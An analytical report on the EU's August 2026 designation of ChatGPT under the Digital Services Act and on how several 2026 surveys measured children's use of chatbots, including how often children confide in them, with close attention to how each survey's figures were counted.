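# Children's use of AI chatbots and the EU's designation of ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

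## What the Commission decided about ChatGPT, and where children came into it

ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, is the first AI chatbot in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU regulation that sets duties for online services. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, placed it there on 31 August 2026. On the same day the Commission added the discussion forum Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox, bringing the number of services in the tier to 28.

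The decision bears on children, meaning here anyone under 18, because a company with a service in the top tier must examine and reduce the harm the service may do to minors. This is one of several risks that OpenAI must now assess. The Commission acted because OpenAI had reported enough users. The decision came at the end of a summer in which UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, and Australia's online safety regulator had both published surveys of how children use AI, but the public record doesn't support reading it as a response to findings like theirs.

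### Two tiers and a threshold

ChatGPT already had the general obligations that the DSA places on any search engine or online platform in the EU, such as publishing its user numbers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission and OpenAI had both treated it as an ordinary online search engine under the law since 2024.

The upper tier is for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly one in ten of the population. It has two categories. Very large online platforms (VLOPs), such as Reddit and Roblox, let users share content with the public. The other category is very large online search engines (VLOSEs). Google Search and Microsoft's Bing were the only two until August, when ChatGPT became the third.

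The Commission's decision to move a service up is called designation. According to the European Commission's press release of 31 August, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the three services have four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", to comply. (Some outlets wrote end of November, which is only three months.) From then on, OpenAI must assess and take measures against "systemic risks", the law's term for harms that a very large service may cause across society. It must also submit to yearly independent audits and open data to vetted researchers. The Commission becomes a supervisor alongside the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Designation is a supervisory status and does not imply that OpenAI has done anything wrong.

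It is less obvious why a chatbot should count as a search engine. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* sets out the legal definition, which covers a service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" on any subject and "returns results in any format". The last phrase matters most here, because it includes a paragraph of prose with links. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it both converses and searches the web. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, adds that users no longer have to switch on a search mode, because the software now searches the live web whenever a question seems to require it. OpenAI did not contest the label.

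So a service must be a search engine or a platform, and it must have enough users. Neither test depends on who the users are. A search engine with 50 million users would qualify even if all of them were adults, and a chatbot with ten million would be too small even if all of them were children.

### What the 159.1 million counts

The Commission based ChatGPT's designation on an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March 2026. This figure is easy to misread in two ways.

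First, the figure covers only people who used ChatGPT's online search features. Vermeulen and Lemoine call these users "only a slice" of the people who use ChatGPT in the EU. OpenAI gives only the search figure on its compliance page, *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, and warns against using it for any purpose other than the law's. The newest average there, for the six months to 30 September 2026, is 185.6 million. It is a single total for the whole EU with no breakdown by age, so nobody can estimate from it how many children in Europe use ChatGPT.

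Second, OpenAI calculated its own user figure. The Commission lists the numbers that companies declare but reserves judgment on how they reached them, as PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes, citing the Commission's supervision page. This hardly matters for ChatGPT, because its declared figure is three and a half times the threshold and no plausible dispute over method would bring it below. Reddit, at 57.2 million, is also some way above it. Roblox is much closer, at 46.6 million on the supervision page, though several news reports gave roughly 48 million. At the lower figure, a small change in the counting rules could have kept Roblox below the threshold.

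### From October 2025 to August 2026

ChatGPT search clearly met the size test. On 22 October 2025, OpenAI reported that it averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, well over twice the threshold, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. The same day, a Commission spokesperson told reporters that an assessment had begun and that such services needed a case-by-case analysis (Euronews, 2025). The Commission made its decision ten months later.

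The delay seems, from outside, to have been over what kind of service ChatGPT is. *Searching for Answers* (2026), an article published in February on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, described the user numbers as unambiguous and the open question as whether a service that composes an answer instead of listing links is legally a search engine. It argued that such a service is. People inside the Commission were leaning the same way. Stieffatre (2026), in *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*, quoted a source there who considered ChatGPT to be like a search engine because it can send a user to a website on request. The source added that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot inside a social network, as Grok is inside X.

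Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told members of the European Parliament on 2 February that the Commission aimed to finish its assessment in the first quarter of the year. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that the assessment was still running in late April, when OpenAI published the new figure of about 159 million. At the end of July, Bloomberg reported a plan to designate ChatGPT and Roblox as early as August. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Reuters that designation was "definitely possible", according to *ChatGPT, Roblox set for the EU's strictest platform rules* (Stan, 2026).

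### What the Commission wrote about minors

The European Commission mentions children once in its press release (IP/26/1772), in the sentence on the new duties, which lists the risks that the three services must assess and mitigate. The list includes the spread of illegal content, then "the negative effects on minors, users' physical and mental well-being", and then fundamental rights, electoral processes and public security.

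That one sentence is the whole passage. It covers ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox together and contains nothing specific to chatbots or to what children do with them. The risks it lists come from the DSA itself, and every very large platform and search engine has to assess them, so the same words would apply to a very large online shop. It is fair to say that the Commission reminded OpenAI of a duty towards minors, but the text does not support the claim that it singled out ChatGPT as a danger to them.

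Virkkunen's two-sentence statement in the full release does not mention children. She says the services will face "a higher standard of scrutiny and accountability", in line with their "large impact on our citizens and society", and that the Commission "will not hesitate to designate any platform that meets the threshold", which is based on user numbers. The Commission cites no survey in the release and gives no statistic about children. Its stated ground for all three designations is that the companies declared at least 45 million users.

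The Commission has shown concern for children elsewhere. Four months earlier, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the EU age verification app* (Virkkunen, 2026), the same commissioner described the protection of children online as "very high on Commission's agenda" and put the DSA first among the means of achieving it. In July the Joint Research Centre (2026), the Commission's in-house science service, announced a survey asking people aged 13 to 25 across the EU how they use chatbots for emotional support and life advice. The findings are meant to inform online safety policy. This concern may have given some officials an extra reason to want ChatGPT in the top tier, but no public document connects it to the August decision, and ChatGPT's 159.1 million declared users were sufficient grounds.

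### Who set the surveys beside the decision

The surveys were available before the designation. Euronews reported UNICEF's findings on 1 July in *20 million children use AI and adopt it faster than adults* (2026). They come from household surveys in ten countries, which UNICEF Innocenti (2026), the agency's research office, ran with the polling company Ipsos. The Australian regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, released its survey of nearly 2,000 children on 3 August, four weeks before the designation. MLex reported the release in *Australian children turn to AI for personal, social reasons, report shows* (2026).

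Three news reports on the designation did not mention any survey of children. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, listed the protection of minors and users' mental and physical wellbeing among the new duties but cited no research on either, although Hajdari had also written the Euronews story on UNICEF's figures two months before. A Financial Times report, published in The Irish Times as *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026), gave "protecting the privacy and security of minors" as one of two examples of what the companies would have to do. An Agence France-Presse report, published in The Straits Times as *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026), quoted the Commission's list of risks word for word.

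The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026) went further and treated the duties on minors as mainly a matter for Roblox. It called them "particularly significant" for Roblox, which has a young audience, and said OpenAI "faces a different problem", namely elections and public security. That is surely right about Roblox, but it looks like a mistake about ChatGPT, because Australian children named ChatGPT as the AI tool they used most. The legal commentary of the following days also focused on other subjects. Olaizola Rosenblat wrote about advertising, recommendations and data access. Vermeulen and Lemoine name minors and mental wellbeing among the risks to examine, but only in passing, in an article mainly about how the search-engine label fits ChatGPT and what follows from it for researchers, publishers and advertising.

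*What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026), published in November, comes closest to pairing a survey with the law. It considers a YouGov poll of 970 French children aged 11 to 17, some of whom said they confide in chatbots, alongside EU regulation. But the poll is separate from UNICEF's and eSafety's, and the law in the title is the EU KIDS Act, a proposal on children's online safety that the Commission presented in September, after the designation.

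There was also a child-safety case for designating ChatGPT before the Commission did so, though it didn't rest on surveys. In September 2025, Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2025) wrote in *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* that chatbots were under growing scrutiny for risks to children and that the DSA had left them in a "regulatory grey zone". In May 2026, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH, 2026) explicitly called for large standalone chatbots to be designated as VLOSEs, in slides on an EU website about child safety. Its material there included the case of a Finnish teenager who reportedly used ChatGPT to plan the stabbing of three classmates. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a VLOSE three months later, but hasn't said whether CCDH's arguments influenced the decision.

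### Assistants and companions

Research on children and chatbots generally separates two kinds of product. An AI assistant is a chatbot marketed mainly for tasks and information, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. An AI companion is a chatbot marketed mainly for friendship, emotional support or romance, such as Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters. The products themselves are growing more alike. *Talking to machines*, the eSafety Commissioner's report on the Australian survey, notes that both kinds now offer memory, personalisation and human-like interaction.

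Children don't keep to the distinction between assistants and companions either. Far more of the Australian children had used an assistant than a companion (78% against 8%), and the eSafety Commissioner's *From homework to heartache* reports that many children already go to mainstream assistants, including ChatGPT, to seek advice, talk through personal problems and look for reassurance. Looking only at companion apps would miss most of this use.

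The Commission classified ChatGPT by its search function, and the words "assistant" and "companion" do not appear in the press release. The category fits ChatGPT awkwardly, because a child who asks it whether her friends secretly hate her is not searching for anything, and the reply may involve no website. A companion app that never searches the web would presumably fall outside the search-engine category however many children used it. That may be why CCDH also wants the EU to add "online chatbots" to the DSA as a separate category when the law comes up for review in 2027.

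It is unclear whether the designation covers that conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine find that the Commission does not appear to have distinguished between ChatGPT's functions, and they leave open whether it will designate the chat function in its own right. They see a case for treating chat as a "related system" of the search engine, which would oblige OpenAI to assess the risks of chat as well. The Commission has kept this option open by claiming, in its press release, the power to investigate the functionalities behind each service and, "where applicable, any related system". It has not yet said whether a chat without a search is a related system.

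## How many children use chatbots, and how three surveys counted them

OpenAI's user figures don't show how many children use ChatGPT, so finding out requires surveying children. Three organisations published large surveys of children in 2026. In Australia, 78% of children aged 10 to 17 had used an AI assistant at some time. In the United States, 67% of those aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot. Across ten other countries, an average of 38% of internet users aged 12 to 17 had used generative AI (software that produces text or images on request).

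Some of the difference between countries is probably real, but the three organisations also asked about different things at different times, so their figures are not a reliable ranking. Differences in wording are the main reason Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families and campaigns on children's technology, reported in 2025 that 72% of US teenagers had used AI companions, while Australia's regulator, less than a year later, found 8%.

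### Who answered the questions

The eSafety Commissioner surveyed 1,950 children online between 2 February and 4 March 2026. It recruited them through Octopus Group, a company whose panel members have agreed to receive questionnaires. A parent on the panel gave consent, and then one child in the family answered. This is a non-probability sample, because people volunteer for the panel and nobody can work out each child's chance of being surveyed. eSafety set quotas for age, gender, state, city or country residence, neighbourhood advantage, Indigenous identity and language, and weighted the answers to remove the small differences left over. The sample therefore resembles Australia on those measures, but families who join survey panels may still be keener on new technology than other families, and eSafety concedes that such skews are hard to correct.

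eSafety showed children a list of named apps and asked which they had ever used and which they had used in the past four weeks. It then sorted the apps into assistants and companions by how they were marketed. It left out single-function tools, such as the image generator Dall-E, and home assistants, such as Alexa. eSafety thinks children may under-report their use of companions because they are embarrassed or want to hide it from a parent.

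Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed a sample of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 online between 18 and 26 March 2026, although the series it belongs to is called a census. Its sampling method is stronger than the Australian survey's because the polling company SSRS recruits its panel mainly from randomly chosen postal addresses. Households therefore have a known chance of selection, which makes a margin of error meaningful. That margin is 3.8 percentage points either way for the full sample and larger for any subgroup. Parents on the panel passed the questionnaire to the child with the most recent birthday.

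The survey's weak point is its response rate, which is 4% when you count both the people who declined to join the panel and the panel members who didn't answer this survey. If the families who took part differ from the rest in a way the weighting misses, the margin of error won't account for the difference.

Before asking any questions, Common Sense Media showed the children a definition of AI with examples: chatbots, AI summaries in search results, image and video generators, learning tools, and writing aids such as Grammarly. The main question was "How often, if ever, do you use or interact with any type of AI?" This definition is so broad that it counts a child who only glances at the AI summary above their search results.

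UNICEF Innocenti's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* takes its figures from Disrupting Harm, a research project on the online sexual exploitation of children that UNICEF runs with the child-protection network ECPAT International and INTERPOL. The questions about AI were a small part of the project. It surveyed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 and about 1,000 of their parents or caregivers in each of ten countries: Armenia, Brazil, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Jordan, Mexico, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Pakistan and Serbia.

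These were household surveys, so families did not need to have joined a panel to take part. UNICEF's *Children are adopting AI technologies more than three times faster than adults* (2026) reports that the sampling had national coverage of 91% to 100%. This is probably the best of the three as a sample of its population, but its data are also the oldest. UNICEF published in June 2026, but the last surveys ended in early 2025, a long time ago for this subject.

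UNICEF asked children whether they had ever used AI and gave six examples: ChatGPT, Snapchat's My AI, Bing Chat and three image generators. Children could also answer that they didn't know what artificial intelligence was, and in the countries with the fewest users a substantial number gave that answer.

### What each percentage is a share of

Each percentage in these surveys is a share of a particular group, which pollsters call the base, and the base often changes from one question to the next. eSafety reports that 20% use an AI assistant or companion at least once a day, but only the 1,539 children who had ever used one answered that question. Twenty per cent of 1,539 is about 308 children, or 15.8% of the full sample of 1,950. Saying that "one in five Australian children" use these tools daily therefore overstates the survey's figure by about a quarter.

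Comparing countries requires the same conversion. Common Sense Media found that 24% of all 1,204 American children in its survey use AI daily. eSafety's 20% becomes 16% when converted to a share of all children surveyed, so the American figure is one and a half times as large. However, the American figure also includes search summaries that a child may never have asked for.

Common Sense Media gives two different bases for the same percentages. Its chart of the kinds of AI that children have used gives the base as the 1,032 children who use AI, but the text treats the percentages as shares of all 1,204 children surveyed. For chatbots, at least, the sample sizes show that the text is right. A later question went only to the 823 children who had used a chatbot, who are 68% of 1,204 but 80% of 1,032. The published figure of 67% must therefore be a share of all children (weighting accounts for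 the one-point difference). A reader who trusted the chart's label would take 67% of the 86% who use AI and wrongly conclude that only 58% of American children had tried a chatbot.

"Ever used" is also a loose measure, because it includes children who tried a chatbot only once. In Australia, 78% of the children surveyed had ever used an assistant, and 65% had used one in the past four weeks. Among those who had ever used an assistant or companion, 48% use one at least a few times a week, 44% use one about once a week or less, and 7% have stopped. The frequent users make up about 38% of all the children surveyed.

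### Why the surveys disagree

Common Sense Media's figure, 86%, is the highest, mostly because it covers any type of AI. Search summaries were the most widely used type, at 75%, followed by chatbots (67%), image generators (41%), learning tools (38%) and writing aids (34%). The 67% figure is the relevant one for a report about chatbots, because the 86% is close to a measure of how many children use a search engine.

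The American figure of 67% is well below the Australian 78%, although the two surveys were only weeks apart. The American sample includes 9-year-olds and the Australian one starts at 10, but that doesn't explain the gap, as the figures for each age group show.

| Age | Any AI, US (Common Sense Media) | Chatbot, US (Common Sense Media) | AI assistant, Australia (eSafety Commissioner) |
|---|---|---|---|
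| 9–12 (Australia 10–12) | 81% | 58% | 64% |
| 13–15 | 89% | 71% | 86% |
| 16–17 | 92% | 77% | 89% |

Among children aged 13 to 15 the gap is 15 points, too large to put down to chance. The wording of the questions probably doesn't explain it either. A list of named apps may help children remember more than a general question about "AI chatbots" does, especially for assistants built into another product, such as Meta AI or Snapchat's My AI. But children hardly need help remembering ChatGPT, and 70% of the Australian children had used it, more than the American figure for all chatbots combined. Either the countries really differ or the Australian panel over-represents families comfortable with technology, and the surveys can't show which.

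UNICEF's 38% seems to be lower mainly because it is older and comes from poorer countries. UNICEF Innocenti points to the date when it compares its figures with the roughly seven in ten children who report using generative AI in Europe, where researchers asked about a year later. The list of examples may also have lowered the figure by a few points, because it left out Gemini and Meta AI, and a child who knew only one of those could have answered no. The other features of the design raised the figure, because UNICEF surveyed no children under 12, who use AI less, and nobody without internet access. A figure for all children aged 10 to 17 in these countries would have been lower than 38%.

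Around this average, national figures ranged from 18% to 50%. Older children were more likely to have used AI in almost every country (44% of those aged 15 to 17, against 33% of those aged 12 to 14), and in six countries more than half of the older group had used it. Boys and girls were equally likely to have used it, as in Australia.

The 38% also appears to be a plain average of ten national results, so Montenegro counts as much as Brazil. The tables in UNICEF Innocenti's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026), a report on the same project's findings about abuse, imply that Brazil has about 16 million internet users aged 12 to 17 and Montenegro about 47,000. UNICEF's other headline number, at least 20 million child users of AI, does take account of population. The tables cover all the countries except Jordan and imply about 59 million internet-using children in those nine. Twenty million is about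 a third of that, so a typical child in these countries was somewhat less likely to have used AI than the 38% suggests.

### 72% or 8%: two meanings of "companion"

*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports Common Sense Media's survey on AI companions, which 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 answered in April and May 2025. The pollster NORC, at the University of Chicago, drew 719 of them from a probability panel and 341 from an opt-in panel, and gives a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. Of the whole sample, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one daily.

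In eSafety's survey, 8% had ever used a companion and 4% had used one in the past four weeks. The two organisations defined "companion" differently.

| | Robb and Mann, 2025 | eSafety Commissioner, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What a companion is | "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want" | "Online chatbot tools (apps, tools or services)" |
| What sets it apart | "designed to have conversations that feel personal and meaningful" | "primarily marketed as sources of friendship, emotional support, romantic companionship" |
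| Where ChatGPT belongs | "It could also include using sites like ChatGPT or Claude as companions" | With the assistants, whatever the child uses it for |
| Who decides | The teenager answering | eSafety's researchers |

The American survey defines companion use by how a child uses a chatbot, while the Australian survey defines it by which product the child uses. A girl who asks ChatGPT what to do about a fight with her best friend can therefore count herself as a companion user in the American survey. In the Australian survey, she ticks "ChatGPT" and the researchers classify her as an assistant user.

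Robb and Mann did try to exclude ordinary use by telling teenagers in the introduction that the survey was not about homework helpers or voice assistants that just answer questions. They admit that some respondents may have counted such use anyway, which would inflate the figures, and the answers give some reason to think so. Asked how they use or view AI companions, 46% of the teenagers chose "as a tool or program". Only 33% picked any social purpose, such as friendship, role-play, emotional support or practising conversation. For the share of American teenagers who had used a chatbot as company, 33% looks like a better estimate than 72%.

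The Australian figures allow a similar adjustment. Of the 1,539 users in eSafety's survey, 54% had used an assistant or companion for at least one personal or social purpose, which is about 43% of all the children. That 43% overstates companion use, because the list of purposes is broad and includes advice about physical health. Still, counting by use in both surveys gives 33% and 43%, compared with headline figures of 72% and 8%.

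The remaining difference has several possible causes. One is age, since the American survey covered only teenagers, and in Australia 10% of teenagers reported using companions, compared with 6% of children aged 10 to 12. Australian children may also have underreported their use of companions, as eSafety suspects. The timing of the surveys is unlikely to explain the difference, because the lower figure is more recent.

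The public mostly saw the 72% figure without its definition. Common Sense Media's press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), called companions "mainstream teen behavior" and did not mention that using ChatGPT as a companion counted. It also announced the organisation's support for legislation to ban companions for minors. Robb and Mann's discussion section omits the definition too. It says that nearly three-quarters of teenagers have used "these platforms", in a report that opens by naming Character.AI, Replika and two similar apps. The survey does not show that nearly three-quarters have used apps like these, and Robb and Mann leave the question of which platforms teenagers use to future research.

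eSafety's figure is the better one for use of the apps themselves. Character.AI was the most used, by 5% of children, followed by Anima and Chai at 2% each. Companion use was much higher in some groups, including children with a disability or diagnosis (12%) and those with a diagnosed mental health condition (17%). Among teenagers who were gay, lesbian, bisexual or otherwise not straight, it was 27%, compared with 8% among their straight peers. The 27% comes from only 96 teenagers, so the exact size of that gap is uncertain. Across all the children, 2% had used a companion whose terms of use restrict it to adults, and 3% had used an assistant with the same restriction.

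Common Sense Media's 2026 survey does not update the American number. Companions are not among the five kinds of AI that it asked about.

### What parents use and what they know

In UNICEF's survey, on average 38% of the children had used AI, compared with 12% of the parents and caregivers. UNICEF Innocenti accurately describes children as over three times more likely to be users. UNICEF's public statement said children were adopting AI "more than three times faster", but a single round of interviews can't measure the speed of adoption. Two groups could adopt AI at the same rate and still show this gap if one had started earlier.

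In Australia, by contrast, more of the parents than the children had used an AI assistant (87% against 78%). The survey was done a year later and in a richer country, which may explain some of the difference, but the parents also belonged to an online survey panel. Their high rate of use adds to the suspicion that the panel overrepresents technically confident people, so the figures are weak evidence that Australian parents in general are ahead of their children. Only 5% of the parents had tried an AI companion.

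Only eSafety asked parents directly what their children used and compared their answers with the children's. Among parents whose child had used an assistant, 85% knew, compared with 43% of those whose child had used a companion. The companion figure is based on only about 160 families (8% of 1,950), but the difference is wide enough to take seriously. Parents who had used an assistant themselves were more likely to know that their child had (87% against 55%). eSafety suggests that familiarity may lead to conversations at home, or that these parents may have set the tool up. The 85% and 43% figures may overstate awareness among parents in general, because every parent surveyed had agreed to let a child answer questions about AI, and the least involved parents are probably the least likely to agree.

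Common Sense Media asked the children themselves whether a parent had ever talked with them about using AI safely, and 56% said yes. Among those who use AI every day, 34% had never had such a conversation. Parents also can't see all of the use, because 44% of the children who use AI do so on a school computer or tablet.

UNICEF Innocenti found that children whose parents restricted what they did online were less likely to have used AI, while encouragement to explore online made no difference. UNICEF sees the first result as a drawback of restricting children too much, because they may miss the chance to build digital skills. A parent worried about chatbots might see it as a sign that the rules work. The survey doesn't show which view is right, because it didn't measure whether children were better off for using AI.

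The 85% also measures less than it seems to, because eSafety asked parents which apps their child had used but not what the child used them for. A father who knows that his daughter has ChatGPT on her phone counts as aware, even if he thinks she uses it for homework when she mostly asks it about her friends.

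## What children confide in chatbots

In Australia, 54% of the children who had used an AI assistant or companion had used it for something personal or social, such as asking for advice about a situation or chatting about their feelings. Nearly all users, and therefore most of that 54%, had also used these tools for practical tasks, such as finding information or editing an essay.

It is much less certain how many children discuss their feelings or worries with chatbots. Converted to shares of all the children surveyed, the figures are about 17% in Australia, 32% in the United States and 4% in UNICEF's ten countries. The three surveys asked different questions, so these figures can't show where children confide most.

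### From homework to personal questions

Much of this happens on ChatGPT because so many children use it. The eSafety Commissioner found that 49% of the Australian children who had used ChatGPT had used it for at least one personal purpose. The share was 34% for Google's Gemini and 24% for Microsoft's Copilot. It was only 45% for companion apps, although companies market them for personal purposes. eSafety again suspects under-reporting, but its list of purposes may also have missed some of what children do with companions.

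"Personal" is a broad category here. A third of users had asked for advice about what to do in a situation, and a third had asked about their physical health, so the 54% includes a boy who asks ChatGPT whether to put ice on his ankle. Fewer had chatted about feelings or challenges in their lives (22%) or sought advice about their mental health or wellbeing (20%). Seventeen per cent had used a chatbot more as company, hanging out with it or talking about their interests, and 7% of teenagers had used one for flirting or romance.

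Children were more likely to use assistants for advice (46% of assistant users, against 28% of companion users) and companions for company, role-play or flirting (43% of companion users, against 28% of assistant users). Similar shares talked about feelings with assistants (20%) and companions (23%). The companion figures are rough because only 77 children had used a companion for any of these purposes.

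eSafety also asked how soon children had started chatting about "quite personal things". Of the 584 who answered about ChatGPT, 9% had done so from the first use, 34% after using it a few times and 35% after using it lots of times. The rest weren't sure or didn't want to say. eSafety infers that practical use gradually becomes more personal as familiarity, and perhaps trust, builds.

That is plausible, but children could give the same answers without having come to trust ChatGPT more. A girl who uses it for homework three times a week, and has a problem worth discussing once a term, will nearly always ask many homework questions before her first personal one. The question went only to children who already used ChatGPT for personal matters, so it doesn't show what share of homework users go on to do so. Based on these answers, though, a parent who looks at how a child uses ChatGPT in the first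 week, and sees only homework, will probably miss any personal use that comes later.

In Australia, chatbot users aged 16 and 17 were more likely than those aged 10 to 12 to have asked for mental health advice (24% against 16%), but about equally likely to have talked about their feelings (23% against 22%). The younger group was more likely to hang out with a chatbot. In the United States, by contrast, AI users aged 16 and 17 were much more likely than those aged 9 to 12 to discuss feelings or personal problems (48% against 29%).

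### How many children talk about their feelings

All three surveys asked about something close to confiding and reported the results as a share of the children who use AI. The last row of the table converts each figure to a share of all the children surveyed.

| | eSafety Commissioner, Australia | Common Sense Media, US | UNICEF Innocenti, ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the children had done | Chatted "about feelings or challenges in my life" | Used AI for "discussing your feelings or personal problems" | Used AI "to seek advice about things that worry you" |
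| Share of users | 22% | 37% | 11% |
| Users as a share of all children surveyed | 79% | 86% | 38% |
| Share of all children surveyed | about 17% | about 32% | about 4% |

The American figure is almost twice the Australian one, even though fewer American children had used a chatbot. The wording of the surveys is a likely reason. Common Sense Media treated search summaries as AI, so a child who typed "why am I always sad" into Google could have answered yes. It also asked how often children did this and counted every answer except "never". The largest group it counted, 14% of AI users, did it less than once a month. The Australian survey had separate options for feelings, mental health and advice about a situation, so some children with a problem may have ticked only one of the last two.

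The American figure is also nearly double the Australian one for health. About 49% of all the American children had asked AI about their health or body, while about 26% of all the Australian children had asked a chatbot about their physical health. This suggests that the American figures are higher because the questions covered more kinds of use, not because American children are unusually ready to confide.

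UNICEF's figure is low for two reasons. Only 38% of the children in its ten countries had used AI, less than half the share in either of the other surveys, and those who had were also much less likely to say they had confided in it (11%, against 22% and 37%). Among child users, the share reached 21% in one country. UNICEF also asked a different kind of question, which could have raised or lowered its figure. Some children who wanted to be listened to rather than advised may have said no, and some who were only worried about a maths exam may have said yes. In six of the ten countries, parents and caregivers were more likely than their children to use AI for advice.

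The UNICEF result is a share of the 20 million children who had used AI, but it is easy to misquote as a share of all children. UNICEF's (2026) public statement of 30 June gives it as "more than 2 million children – or 1 in 10", which sounds like one in ten of all children. The research brief also mixes bases when it describes UNICEF Innocenti's 11% as similar to a Brazilian study's finding that 10% discuss personal problems with generative AI. The Brazilian figure is a share of all children who use the internet, and the matching UNICEF figure is 4%, less than half as high.

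Few children would prefer to take a personal problem to a chatbot. Common Sense Media asked all 1,204 children whom they would go to first if they had the choice. For feelings or personal problems, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. For questions about their health or body, 73% chose an adult and 12% a chatbot, though 27% of children who use AI every day chose a chatbot. Children may be more willing to ask a chatbot about health because these questions often have factual answers and can be embarrassing to ask aloud.

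Of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 25% agreed that they sometimes feel AI understands them better than most people do. Those who agreed were about 8% of all the children surveyed. Among AI users who had never discussed their feelings with it, only 3% agreed. Confiding in AI may create this feeling, or children who already feel misunderstood may be more likely to confide in it. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

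### The reasons children give

In Australia, 29% of users gave at least one personal or social reason for using a chatbot, about half the share who had used one for personal purposes. Children may therefore see much of their personal use as looking something up. The most common personal or social reason was wanting to ask about something private or embarrassing (12%), followed by wanting to talk without being judged (10%). Some found it hard to talk to real people (7%) or wanted to practise chatting or being in certain situations (7%).

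Another reason, given by 6% of users, was that they had nobody else to talk to. They make up about 5% of all the children surveyed.

Some British teenagers explained their reasons at more length in focus groups for *Me, myself and AI* (2025), by the children's online safety non-profit Internet Matters. The 27 participants were regular chatbot users aged 13 to 17. A 17-year-old girl said she asks ChatGPT how to handle a situation when "I don't really want to bug somebody else with it". A boy of the same age had asked for ways to cope with exams and got advice about breathing exercises, drinking water and going for walks. Another boy, aged 14, wanted help wording something kind to say to a friend.

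The groups also show that the type of app is a poor guide to what a child discusses with it. One 15-year-old girl used Replika, a companion app, to decide how to wear her hair to school and what would suit her bedroom.

### "Like talking to a friend"

Internet Matters also surveyed 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 in the UK in April and May 2025. Of the 638 who had used a chatbot, 23% had used one to seek advice, 18% for "just chatting", 6% because they wanted a friend and 3% for emotional help or therapy. Among all the children surveyed, about 15% had used one for advice and 2% for emotional help or therapy. The 2% is far below the Australian 17% for chatting about feelings, but a child who complains to ChatGPT about her sister probably wouldn't call that therapy.

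The finding that drew most attention was that 35% of children who use chatbots agreed that talking to one is like talking to a friend. Far fewer had gone looking for a friend, so many of the 35% may have been describing the chatbot's friendly tone rather than a bond with it. The question format also matters, because people tend to agree with survey statements. The 35% agreed with a statement, while the 6% chose from a list of reasons. Similarly, 12% of the British users agreed that they use chatbots because they have no one else to speak to, twice the share who picked a similar reason from eSafety's list.

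The chart behind the 35% is also labelled as covering 990 children who had used a chatbot, which is impossible if only 638 of the 1,000 surveyed had. Internet Matters may have printed the wrong numbers under the chart, or asked children who had never used a chatbot to respond to the statements.

A newer British poll of children aged 11 to 16, commissioned by the telecoms company Vodafone, gave similar results. The Star's *Third of children who use AI chatbots* (2026) reported that 31% of those who had used a chatbot would describe it as like a friend. According to The Independent, 24% had turned to one for advice on difficult situations and 17% said talking to it felt safer than talking to a person.

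Six in ten parents told Internet Matters that they worry their children believe chatbots are real people. The teenagers in the focus groups were less confused than parents feared. A 14-year-old boy who uses Character.AI when his friends are offline said it could feel like socialising with someone, and that this was fine because "not everything has to be exactly real". He knew it was a chatbot and still enjoyed the company, so telling him that it is a machine would probably change very little.

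### Who confides most

In the Australian survey, children with a diagnosed mental health condition were among the most likely to confide in chatbots. Of those who used chatbots, 39% had sought advice from them about their mental health or wellbeing, compared with 18% of users without a disability or diagnosis. In the same two groups, 35% and 20% had talked to chatbots about feelings or challenges. Parents reported the diagnoses, so the comparison group includes children with undiagnosed conditions, and the true gap could be wider or narrower.

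The differences were also large between straight teenagers and those eSafety calls sexually diverse, meaning teenagers who are gay, lesbian, bisexual, otherwise not straight or still working out their sexuality. Among users in this group, 37% had talked to a chatbot about their feelings, compared with 21% of straight teenagers. They were more than twice as likely to have hung out with one (30% against 13%) and four times as likely to have used one for flirting or romance (21% against 5%). eSafety suggests they may be looking for connection they can't easily find offline, where they may know few people like themselves.

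Both groups are small, with 126 users who had a diagnosed mental health condition and 86 sexually diverse teenagers. Even in a random sample, a figure of 37% from 86 people could be about ten points too high or too low, and this sample came from a volunteer panel. It is reasonable to conclude that these children confide more than others, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

Other surveys found a similar pattern among children who struggle socially. In the United States, 48% of AI users who found it hard to make friends had discussed their feelings or problems with AI, against 31% of those who found it easy. Lonely children were also more likely to do so. In the UK, 16% of the users whom Internet Matters classes as vulnerable (about 21 children) had wanted a friend, compared with 4% of the others. The vulnerable group covers children who get special educational support or need professional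 help for a physical or mental health condition, so it is much broader than children with a mental health diagnosis.

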